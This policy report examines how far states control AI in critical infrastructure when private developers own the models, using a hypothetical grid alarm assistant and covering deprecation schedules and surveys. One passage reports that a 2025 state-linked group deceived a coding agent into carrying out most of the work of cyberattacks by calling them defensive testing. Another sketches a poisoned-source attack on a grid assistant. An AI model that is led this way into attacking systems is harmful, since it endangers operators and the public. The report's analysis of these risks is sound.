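# Do states control the AI in their critical infrastructure when private developers control the models?

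## What would it mean for a state to control an AI system that a private company built?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few private companies, nearly all of them in the United States or China, make and update these models and often run them for their customers. Power companies, hospitals, banks and armed forces have begun to use them in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Governments already have legal authority over this infrastructure. They license and inspect the companies that run it and can order them to change how they work. It is less clear how much control this authority gives them when part of the system is a model that a company in another country owns and can alter overnight. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty,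 presented a package of laws that she said should ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026).

### Who has a hand on the model

One hypothetical case is a company that runs the high-voltage grid of a mid-sized country with no frontier AI developer of its own. When a line fails, equipment across the network sends alarms to the control room, most of them triggered by consequences of the fault rather than its cause. The company has bought an assistant that sorts the alarms, groups related ones and answers staff questions in ordinary language. The assistant uses a frontier model to process the language. A foreign company trained the model, which runs in a data centre abroad, so each question is sent there and the answer is sent back.

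The company is invented, but tools of this kind exist. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, demonstrated an alarm assistant called aLLarMa in March 2026. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a utility can run the assistant on its own server or a laptop with an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), or run it in a private cloud that uses frontier models. The tool explains alarms, and its 2026 version has also begun to suggest basic actions.

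Some comparable tools run locally. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, describes the Fraunhofer institute's GridCompanion, which runs entirely on the grid company's own machines with European models such as Mistral Small 4. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that also runs on the premises, and lists "No cloud" among the commitments of American utilities. The invented company is therefore among the more exposed to outside influence. It is a useful case because every party that could matter has some influence over its assistant.

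The developer trained the model, keeps the only copies and decides which version customers get. The cloud host owns the machines that run the model. The host is sometimes the developer, but often it is one of the large American cloud companies. Chavez notes that these companies hold most of the controls that worry foreign governments: accounts, updates, encryption and the infrastructure.

The software integrator, the firm that built the assistant around the model, also has some control. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) calls this surrounding software the "harness", ordinary code that connects models to users and tools and determines what the models may be used for. An integrator's early design choices can determine how much a customer depends on one supplier. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a research tool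 that diagnoses grid failures and tests repairs in simulation. Its builders used OpenAI's GPT-4o because they had built the tool on OpenAI's own method for letting a model call other software. EPRI's assistant for grid studies, Raphson, instead reaches ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a locally run model through one vendor-neutral interface. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents another research system, whose builders put the control-room rules in a layer outside the model. The rules held with four different models but failed once the builders removed that layer. In such a design, the part that keeps the assistant within bounds does not belong to the model's developer.

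The operator is the grid company, which answers to a regulator if the power goes out and employs people who can still read alarms themselves. Two governments are also involved. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though they are dependent to varying degrees. Here the producer state has jurisdiction over the developer, and the dependent state over the grid.

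### Weights, inference and updates

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers its developer produced by training it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but not in the memory of any single AI chip, so the model is easier to copy than to run.

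Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It requires specialised chips, electricity and skilled staff. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it, whether or not the developer approves. The grid company in the example has only hosted access, which consists of an account, a password-like key and an address to which its software sends text. It has neither the weights nor the hardware, so it would lose the use of the model as soon as the developer closed the account.

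Updates are subtler, because the control-room staff will notice only that the assistant behaves differently. The developer may replace the model's weights. It may also keep the weights and change the standing instructions that the model receives before each question, or tighten the filters that block certain answers. Update authority is the power to decide which version, instructions and filters a user receives. With hosted access, the developer holds this authority except where a contract limits it. Other arrangements divide it differently, and the most extreme is an isolated deployment, in which the model runs on the user's own machines with no connection to the developer.

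### Formal authority and practical control

The dependent state has plenty of formal authority, meaning the legal right to give orders about a system. It can forbid the grid company to use the assistant, make it keep records, or write conditions into its licence. It can also legislate for the foreign developer, at least while the developer wants to do business there. Practical control means being able to get the result the state wants in the time available.

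Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, draws nearly the same line between legal and operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, while operational sovereignty is the ability to observe the state of a system, make decisions on local conditions, validate those decisions and act on them. Cruzes is a network engineer at Ciena, which makes optical networking equipment, but he writes in a personal capacity. His paper is mostly about electricity, cooling and fibre. He argues that control over models and data does not matter if nobody can build, power or cool the systems that run them.

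That is true, but in the case of the alarm assistant, the dependent state lacks the model's weights. Even with abundant power, its own data centres and enough chips to fill them, it could not run the model without those weights. His distinction still applies when the missing resource is the weights rather than computing capacity. His remark that sovereignty lies on a spectrum also applies, with a country's place on it depending on which layers it controls and which dependencies it knowingly accepts.

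The words "in the time available" are an important part of the definition. A regulator that could win a court order against the developer after eight months has real power in a billing dispute, but that order would come too late for a control room that has minutes to respond to a storm.

### Five abilities

This report's working test of practical control has five parts: whether the state can observe what a model does, stop it, keep it running against the supplier's will, freeze or restore a version, and replace it. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on military AI, argues that the US government must keep the authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, go back to an earlier one and continue essential operations if relations with the vendor break down. This list leaves out observation, and "continue" could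 mean either keeping the same model running or getting the work done some other way, which require very different preparations.

The grid company can log every question and answer, and check the answers against the real state of the network. But it cannot see which filters the developer has changed, or whether the cloud host has moved the work to other machines.

Nearly everyone involved can stop the assistant. The operator can switch it off, and the operator's government can order the operator to do so. The integrator, the cloud host and the developer can each cut off the service. The producer state can order the developer to withdraw the model, as the United States in effect did in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models for all customers.

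Any one of the parties an AI assistant depends on can stop it, but almost all of them must keep cooperating for it to keep running. If a grid company uses the assistant to sort alarms and the developer chooses or is forced to withdraw, the company loses the assistant. The law may require continuity of service, and a court may award damages for breach, but the alarms will still arrive unsorted. A state can therefore be able to ban a model but unable to keep it running. It would issue an order in either case, but a ban needs only the obedience of parties within the country.

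An operator freezes a version by continuing to use the one it tested, and restores that version by going back to it after a bad update. With hosted access, the operator can ask for either and may have a contract that promises it for a while, but the old version remains available only as long as the developer keeps serving it.

Replacing the model depends least on the developer and most on the operator's preparation. The operator needs staff, older software or a second model that can take over the work, and an assistant that keeps working when the underlying model changes. A vendor-neutral interface helps with the latter, but someone still has to test on the operator's own alarms whether the second model sorts them as well as the first.

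There are other cases in which a party has some of these abilities but not others. An operator with a good second model can replace the first one even if it can't continue running it, and that may be enough for sorting alarms. An operator that has downloaded an open-weight model can continue running it and freeze it for as long as its hardware lasts, but has no claim on the developer for improvements. The developer has given up the ability to stop that model, and its government has lost it too, because neither can recall copies already on other people's machines. When people argue about whether a state "has control" of a model without specifying an ability, both sides are usually right, but about different abilities.

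### Who decides what the contract leaves open

The grid company should write a better contract, but no contract can cover every possible event, because writing down every right would cost too much. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, gave economists' standard account of what happens in the remaining cases. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as the possession of these residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run worth having. The contract has no clause for a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides.

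Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the idea to a single right, the right to exclude others from using the asset. They also observe that an owner who dislikes how one worker performs can dismiss that worker and keep the rest. A customer who buys the same service from an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm, including its workers and assets. With hosted AI, the grid company is much like that customer, because it cannot reject last night's filter change and keep the model unless the developer lets it.

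Who holds the right to exclude also affects what people are willing to invest. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, but only on one particular yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives him 80, less than his cost, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains only with the customer, gets 120 and goes ahead. Suppose the grid company likewise spends 100 on training staff and rebuilding procedures around one model, for a gain of 240. If both the developer and the cloud host can block the service, an even split leaves the company with 80. Real prices do not come from even splits, but an operator with no control over the model plausibly has reason to invest in things that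 keep their value under any model. *Going Headless?* (2026) similarly advises specialised software firms that reach their users through a large AI platform to keep control of the audit log, the review process and the professional sign-off, because no contract can cover every way in which the platform's owner may change its rules.

The theory's starting point fits frontier models well. A supply agreement for the alarm assistant can set the price, the uptime and the country where data stays. It will probably not settle what happens if a researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards, or if the developer decides that grid control is too dangerous a use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about data, that nobody can consent today to uses that nobody has yet conceived. By default, the party that holds and serves the model's weights decides what the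 agreement leaves open about the model.

Under this theory, states that take the weights for themselves also run a risk. Grossman and Hart argue that when one party gains residual rights, the other loses them and has less reason to invest. A government that owned the alarm model outright could keep it running, but there might be nobody with the necessary skill still improving it.

In other respects a model is unlike a printing press. Whoever holds a press can keep others from using it, but a model's weights can exist in many copies, so its legal owner and the party able to run it may be different. Once the operator has a copy on its own machines, the developer can still enforce the licence in court, but it can no longer simply cut off access. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* raises a broader objection to the whole approach: an asset has many attributes, policing each of them costs money,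 and full ownership exists only if enforcement is perfect.

The assistant depends on several assets. It needs weights, chips, the integrator's code and live data from the grid, and each is close to useless for this purpose without the others. Hart and Moore conclude that assets this dependent on each other should have a single owner, because every extra owner can hold up the rest. Ownership of frontier AI in infrastructure is mostly divided, contrary to their advice.

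Grossman and Hart's theory fits this case least well in what happens after an unforeseen event. They assume that the parties can then renegotiate at no cost and will reach an efficient result, with ownership mainly determining who gets the larger share. The publisher, for example, gets the second print run and pays more for it. Control room operators cannot count on this, partly because they have no time to bargain and partly because the developer may have nothing to sell. If the producer state has forbidden the service, the developer cannot supply it at any price. Grossman and Hart's definition allows for this, since an owner has all the rights that it has not given away and that "the government or some other party" has not taken by force. That last condition is an aside in their theory, but it may be the most important part for a dependent state, and explaining it requires an account of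 governments.

### The chokepoint effect

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many economic networks come to route most of their traffic through a few hubs, because hubs are efficient and newcomers join where others already are. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Nobody built SWIFT as a weapon, but a state with authority over a hub can make it hand over information (the "panopticon effect") or can limit or penalise others' use of it (the "chokepoint effect").

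A state has these powers only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and institutions that let it use that position. Farrell and Newman find that the United States, acting with its allies, could both gather information from financial messaging and cut other countries off from it. In internet communications, the United States could gather information by itself, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

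Frontier models meet both conditions, at least on the American side. There are few developers, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries hold roughly nine tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI. The institutions include sanctions and export controls, which Chavez names as the legal basis for cutting off access or updates. He distinguishes this "kill switch" from the "long arm", the power to obtain data that an American provider holds abroad. The kill switch corresponds to the chokepoint, and the long arm to the panopticon. Through the long arm, the producer state may be able to obtain the alarm questions that the grid company sends, while the company and its own government cannot look inside the developer's systems.

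AI models differ from SWIFT in why customers depend on them, which weakens the comparison. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but the grid company gains little if its neighbours choose the same model. If a rival developer offers something nearly as good, the company can switch alone, though it would have to bear any switching costs. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Frontier models lie somewhere between such goods and SWIFT. They have few suppliers mostly because staying at the frontier is expensive, with costs growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That expense limits competition much more among the best models than among models good enough to sort alarms. The strength of the chokepoint therefore depends on how much the task needs the best models.

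The strength of the chokepoint also depends on how the model is supplied. Every query to a hosted model has to pass through the provider's servers, just as every payment message has to pass through the hub. An operator with its own copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, so it can be cut off only from future versions, repairs and the chips needed to run them.

In the cases that Farrell and Newman study, businesses build a central position for commercial reasons and a state then makes use of it. AI developers also differ from these businesses in having their own policies about who may use their models and for what. Chavez treats this discretion as a separate risk and gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from Washington. A developer may even resist its own government. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute,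 counts the confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military use of its model Claude among the events that unsettled the industry in 2026. A dependent state would therefore need firm promises from both the producer state and the developer, and any order from the developer's government would override the developer's promise.

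## How deeply are frontier models built into critical infrastructure?

Operators questioned by regulators and researchers mostly use the new general-purpose models to advise staff and help with software. Agents have become common in finance, though people still approve most of what they do. Physical equipment runs largely on older and narrower programs. If a foreign developer suddenly withdrew its model, many offices would be disrupted for a short time, but the power would probably stay on. This assessment excludes tools that staff use without permission and cyber defence, where an operator's need for the best models depends partly on what its attackers have.

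### Four kinds of use

The hypothetical grid company's alarm assistant advises staff, who make the decisions themselves. Without it they would work more slowly and perhaps make more mistakes, but they could carry on. Models also write and maintain software. Code that a model has written keeps running after the model becomes unavailable, and the loss becomes apparent only when somebody has to repair code that no employee fully understands.

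An agent is a model with permission to act through other programs. It might open a repair order, search a customer database or change a setting. Losing the agent stops the task itself, possibly halfway through. In direct control, the model's output moves physical equipment, such as a breaker or a valve, with no person in between. If the model becomes unavailable, the operator may have only seconds or minutes to replace it.

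OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists American uses of AI in infrastructure, including dashboards on top of industrial control systems, real-time load management and, recently, groups of agents that support decisions. It also reports that 80% of infrastructure owners and operators are private, so the government has to learn from companies what AI most of the country's infrastructure uses.

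Surveys rarely sort uses in this way. Most count "AI", which can mean anything from an old forecasting program to Claude. Some count "generative AI", which includes small models on a local server as well as frontier models. Neither measures the use of frontier models specifically, and the number of systems is a poor guide to dependence. A bank might hardly miss two hundred chat tools but be unable to open without a single fraud system.

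### What banks and power companies report

Finance has the most detailed numbers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published their fourth AI survey on 26 October 2026. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the mix of respondents and the questions had changed. Most of the detail covers only the 105 firms that answered the full survey, not the whole sector.

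Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models, made up 17% of use cases. A system isn't quite the same as a use case, but the change in wording is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

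Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that fewer than one in ten respondents expected to let agents approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

Outside companies provided 39% of the AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, so firms rely on outsiders more for the systems that matter most. For these highly material outside systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. A regulator who asked such a bank how its model behaves might get an answer that came largely from the vendor. The three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with such suppliers. Reliance is also very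 uneven among the banks and insurers, since ten respondents ran 62% of all highly material systems.

Outside Britain, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) likewise finds AI mostly in internal work. It puts adoption at 75% for software engineering and 74% for customer support, counting everything from the pilot stage upwards, and at 58% for fraud detection. The software engineering figure probably matters most, because everything else in a bank runs on its software.

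The best recent survey on electricity is a US one, in which Deloitte questioned executives at 60 investor-owned utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI* reports that every company was piloting or deploying traditional AI, while 68% were doing so with generative AI, 42% with "physical AI" (usually AI in machines such as drones and robots), and 38% with agents. A company with one small agent trial would count toward that 38%. The most mature applications were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. Much of this work is finding patterns in images and sensor readings, which older machine learning does well, so the survey does not show that a power company needs a frontier model for it.

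### Water, communications, hospitals and defence

Neither the British nor the American survey covers water or communications. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. They describe official adoption of frontier AI in such organisations as cautious and tightly controlled. Long planning cycles and old systems explain some of the delay. One manager worked in five-year cycles, and another organisation still had databases from the 1980s. The operators most often approved Microsoft Copilot, an assistant inside office software.

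AI use in health care and the wider public sector is mostly still planned. Dagens, a Danish news site, relays a report by the broadcaster TV 2 that European authorities are considering AI for health support, welfare administration and casework. The Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million public-sector working hours by 2035, but this forecast doesn't show what hospitals use today. By June 2026, however, European public authorities were already among the users of the two Anthropic models that the American order took away, according to the same report.

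Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over the company's terms shows that a frontier model has reached at least one armed force. It does not show how many military systems would fail without the model, and armed forces have obvious reasons not to publish a list of them.

Governments also have difficulty seeing how far civilian infrastructure depends on AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK government's AI Security Institute to develop a way of monitoring AI in that infrastructure. The project starts from the finding that there is "limited visibility" of where operators deploy AI, how far they depend on it and whether they could recover from its failure. The researchers are using detailed evidence from energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications, to produce indicators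 of how exposed operators are, where the weaknesses come from and how well operators manage them.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap. *SoK*, a systematic review of frontier AI in infrastructure security (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), has little on how deeply any sector has adopted the technology. It screened 250 sources and kept 226, some of which it counted under more than one heading. Of these, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend, 65 with ways of compromising data, models and suppliers, 40 with who keeps control when an AI system is under stress, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. The review warns that these counts measure what people have written about, not how often anything happens. Its main finding is that security research tends to assume models that researchers can inspect and test offline, while operators run old equipment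 around the clock with components that a vendor controls. The review also argues that compromising one shared model could affect many operators at once, but the evidence for such cascades is sparse.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) go much further in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They base this on a year of research and long experience with putting new technology into critical systems. Their judgement deserves weight as a view of where adoption is heading, but it concerns AI in general rather than frontier models. The Deloitte figures fit it fairly well if "essential" means that the work would go noticeably worse without AI, but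 they don't show that the power supply would fail.

### The tools nobody approved

Official surveys also miss shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the employer has not approved. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 Australian operators said it was happening. The other operator had blocked unapproved tools early on. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff were involved, and others were just as sure that the practice was widespread. It had often begun before the employer had a policy and continued after the employer provided an approved tool.

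Staff used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations and help with code. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of no unapproved agents, no use of such tools in safety-critical work and no major incident. The known breaches mostly involved documents. Employees had put engineering drawings and regulatory submissions into ChatGPT, and one organisation's data-protection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The interviewees were senior people describing their own organisations, so they may well have missed what happened on the front line. The sample of 27 operators also cannot represent a country, let alone several.

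An engineer who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a report depends on it only slightly, because the engineer could still write the report without it. The dependence is more serious among administrators with wide access to the operator's systems, some of whom were also using unapproved tools. The organisation can come to rely on a script that one of them wrote with a chatbot's help, with no record of where it came from.

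Operators can also come to depend on AI that none of their employees sought out. Several operators complained that vendors were turning on AI features in software the operators had already approved. Their security teams had assessed the software without those features. A state that asks such an operator for a list of its AI systems will get one that omits the new features, even though the operator answers honestly.

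The Australian case shows that a government can restrict a tool it knows about. Every organisation in the study had blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek, following government advice. In terms of the five abilities, the state could stop the model fairly easily on company networks. Stopping it on phones and home computers is harder, and several interviewees opposed stricter blocking because it would push use to places they could no longer see. Dependence tends to go unnoticed partly because operators don't know about some of the tools they use, and the state can't arrange replacements for those tools.

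### Defending against attackers who use the same models

Frontier models can increase the risks to an operator that doesn't use them, because it still has to defend itself against people who do. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that on 1 April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a risk to the whole financial system. By July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the cyber and operational risks to financial stability.

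Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent by presenting the attack as defensive testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. They also cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. None of the models completed the attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

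The same abilities help defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Big Sleep, a Google agent that in July 2025 found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database before attackers could exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which twelve technology companies use its Mythos Preview model to find and repair flaws in important software. POWER's *Project Glasswing*, written for the electricity industry, reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system that many firewalls use. The article mostly relays claims by Anthropic and its partners, who sell security products and AI services. But it also warns that control systems are decades old and take days to patch, and that concern does not depend on the exact number of flaws.

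Cyber defence may be the use of AI in critical infrastructure that depends most on frontier models, at least for operators with the staff to use the best ones. Attackers keep improving, and a tool that finds last year's flaws may miss the ones that a newer model can find, so defenders need models close to the frontier. Sorting alarms is less demanding, since a model that is good enough this year will probably be good enough next year.

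How much a country loses when a developer cuts it off depends on which models its attackers can still use. If the developer withdraws a model from everyone, attackers who rented it lose it too, though they could turn to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report on a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. (The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.) Defenders can download Kimi K3 too. The danger arises when an attacker can use a better, closed model that the defender has lost. An attacker who works for a producer state,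 or who deceives a developer as the group in 2025 did, could be in that position.

Some of the protection also reaches countries without access to Mythos. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in an operating system and publishes a patch, a Danish water company can install it. This helps much less with software that only the water company uses, or with equipment that no longer gets patches.

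Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure from losing frontier models "prospective rather than immediate". Basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and the AI-run campaigns so far have used unpatched systems, default passwords and services that operators had left open to the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) describes the people who defend essential services as often "cyber-poor". A small water company with a default password on its pumps would benefit more from changing the password than from guaranteed access to the best model, partly because it may have nobody to run the model or to repair what it finds.

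### Is the worry premature?

Frontier models are arguably peripheral to running a power grid. The equipment that keeps the current flowing mostly uses conventional automation or machine learning built for a single task. These systems often run on the operator's own machines and do not need permission from a frontier AI developer.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that monitors power lines, isolates faults, adjusts heating and cooling in buildings, or shifts demand to cheaper hours. None of these jobs obviously requires a general-purpose model. American national laboratories have built their own specialised grid model, which in demonstrations did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to an official quoted in MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Even conventional automation spreads slowly,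 so utilities are unlikely to let a general-purpose model control their breakers next year. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 141 people in the North American industry, only 12% of utilities had fully deployed systems that find a fault, isolate it and restore power around it.

The objection looks right about physical control, at least for now. But it doesn't justify ignoring frontier models, because an operator can also lose control of its equipment in slower ways. A model that writes maintenance plans influences which transformers a crew inspects and which it postpones. A model that writes code for the narrow, locally held system helps change that system, even though the system never contacts the model's developer. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid assistant that has no access to any switch. An attacker corrupts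 one of its sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator carries it out.

Loss of skill worries people more, though the evidence for it is thinner. After five years with a good alarm assistant, the grid company's experienced staff may have retired, and their replacements may have sorted alarms by hand only in training. RAND Europe lists such deskilling among the weaknesses that build up gradually and are hard to detect before something breaks. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. These are expectations, not measurements of lost skill in control rooms. They are plausible because skills fade without practice, and an operator could easily test them by switching the assistant off for a day and watching how staff manage.

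An operator may also not be able to avoid AI entirely. In another study, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of operators with AI. The whole grid began to perform worse, because operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of those who had it. Real grids have rules, and their operators can phone each other, which a simulation may leave out. But if the effect is real, a cautious operator will come under pressure to buy the same kind of tool as its neighbours, even if it has doubts about the supplier.

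Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and then struggled with the cyber threats that followed. They want operators to build in resilience now, before it becomes too costly to change course. The comparison is a fair answer to the objection that this is premature, since a utility in 1995 could correctly have said that its turbines didn't depend on the internet. How much operators should spend on resilience now depends on how long it would take to replace a model, and that time can grow while the model is still only giving advice.

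## What can a developer change or withdraw after a model is in service?

Developers promise less than a year's notice before retiring a model, which is too little for an operator that needs a year to replace one. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to *Model deprecations*, its schedule for customers. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. A developer can also change a model's weights, standing instructions or safety filters, refuse a class of request, throttle use, change the price, exclude customers by region or ownership, or suspend an account. Many of these actions can take effect within minutes.

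### Levers that act at once

When the grid company's alarm assistant sends a question to a hosted model, the developer's systems first check the account, its usage limits and perhaps its location. A filter may screen the question. The systems then add the standing instructions, the model produces an answer, and a second filter may screen the answer. Everything in this chain except the model is ordinary software or text, which the developer can change without training anything and usually without asking the customer.

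A developer can change how the assistant behaves without changing the model's name or version number. New instructions might make it open every answer with a warning, which pushes the likely cause of the fault down the screen. A tighter filter might wrongly flag a question about opening breakers remotely as the start of an attack.

A developer can also refuse a whole class of requests, or answer them only for customers it has approved. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two access tiers for approved cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The November *Changelog* adds GPT-6 Cyber, which customers have to set up through Daybreak before they can use it. OpenAI will shut down an older cyber model on 1 February 2027 and lists its replacement as "the most capable cyber model available to you". For a power company without the right approval, that may be a much weaker model.

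Throttling means limiting how much a customer can ask, or sending the excess to a smaller model. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that OpenAI had capped paying ChatGPT users at 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking and sent further questions to a smaller version. That was a consumer product, and a grid company would normally negotiate its own limits. But a storm produces many alarms and questions at once, so staff would be most likely to reach any limit when they most needed the assistant.

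Suspending an account is the bluntest measure a developer can take quickly. Since February 2024, OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 networks that abused its services, according to *Shields Up* (2025), a blog post summarising its October 2025 threat report. The figure covers groups that OpenAI had identified as abusers, so it doesn't show how likely a power company is to lose its account by mistake.

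Excluding customers by region or ownership is just as quick if the developer knows who its customers are, but it often doesn't know enough about them. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone. Changing the price takes longer because a contract normally fixes it for a period. A price rise doesn't stop the assistant, but an operator with no second model has little choice except to pay.

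A service sometimes stops without anyone deciding to stop it. An incident report from OpenAI describes about 30 minutes when requests to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 models, o3 and the company's coding models slowed down or failed. Automated systems that allocate computing capacity to the models had interfered with each other. An operator whose fallback was another OpenAI model could have had trouble with both.

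### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Customers usually guard against unannounced changes by version pinning, which means that their software requests an exact dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the developer can redirect to a newer model. Private DevOps, in advice to software teams, says that a pinned version produces an error on the day the developer retires it, while the model behind a general name can change without notice. The error is preferable in a control room, because staff who see it know that they have to sort the alarms themselves.

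An undated model name does not always switch to a newer model when the old one is retired. Anthropic's notice for Claude Opus 4.5 retires the undated name together with the dated one, and OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the end date for both names of GPT-5. Pinning a version fixes the model, but the developer can still change the filters, usage limits and account checks around it unless the contract says otherwise.

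Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In January and June 2025 it announced retirements about six months ahead. Since December 2025, every announcement with a date has come 60 to 62 days ahead, and the promised minimum is 60. Anthropic also tells customers, for each new model, a date before which it does not expect to retire it, about a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that date is 22 September 2027.

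A year is a short time for infrastructure. Anthropic retired the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after fourteen months. The Australian manager who planned in five-year cycles would go through about four such models in each. A customer can also move to a replacement that is itself close to retirement. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that anything relying on Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date, and recommended Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's schedule allows it to retire Sonnet 4.6 from 17 February 2027, eight months later.

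OpenAI's six-month notice period applies to generally available models. Specialised variants get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company does not always seem to keep to the six months. On 14 October 2026 it gave customers three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Both look like generally available models, and OpenAI does not explain the shorter notice in its schedule.

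The case of GPT-4o also shows the risk of relying on informal assurances. After OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT in 2025, it told VentureBeat that "we do not currently plan to deprecate older models" in the API, which other companies' software uses to reach a model. VentureBeat concluded that businesses did not need to worry. OpenAI had also said that it would give notice if its plans changed, and it later gave that notice. It never promised to keep the model, but a hurried customer could easily have read the statement as a promise.

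The developer can usually bring a retired model back. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT once after users complained, then announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model again on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026).

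### How the new version behaves

Developers document some of the differences between versions. Many customers set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to a low value to get more repeatable answers. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer sets temperature to anything other than the default, and the October 2026 version of its API removes the setting for every model. Anthropic advises customers to steer the model through written instructions instead. An operator whose assistant relied on a low temperature to word the same alarm the same way each time would need another method.

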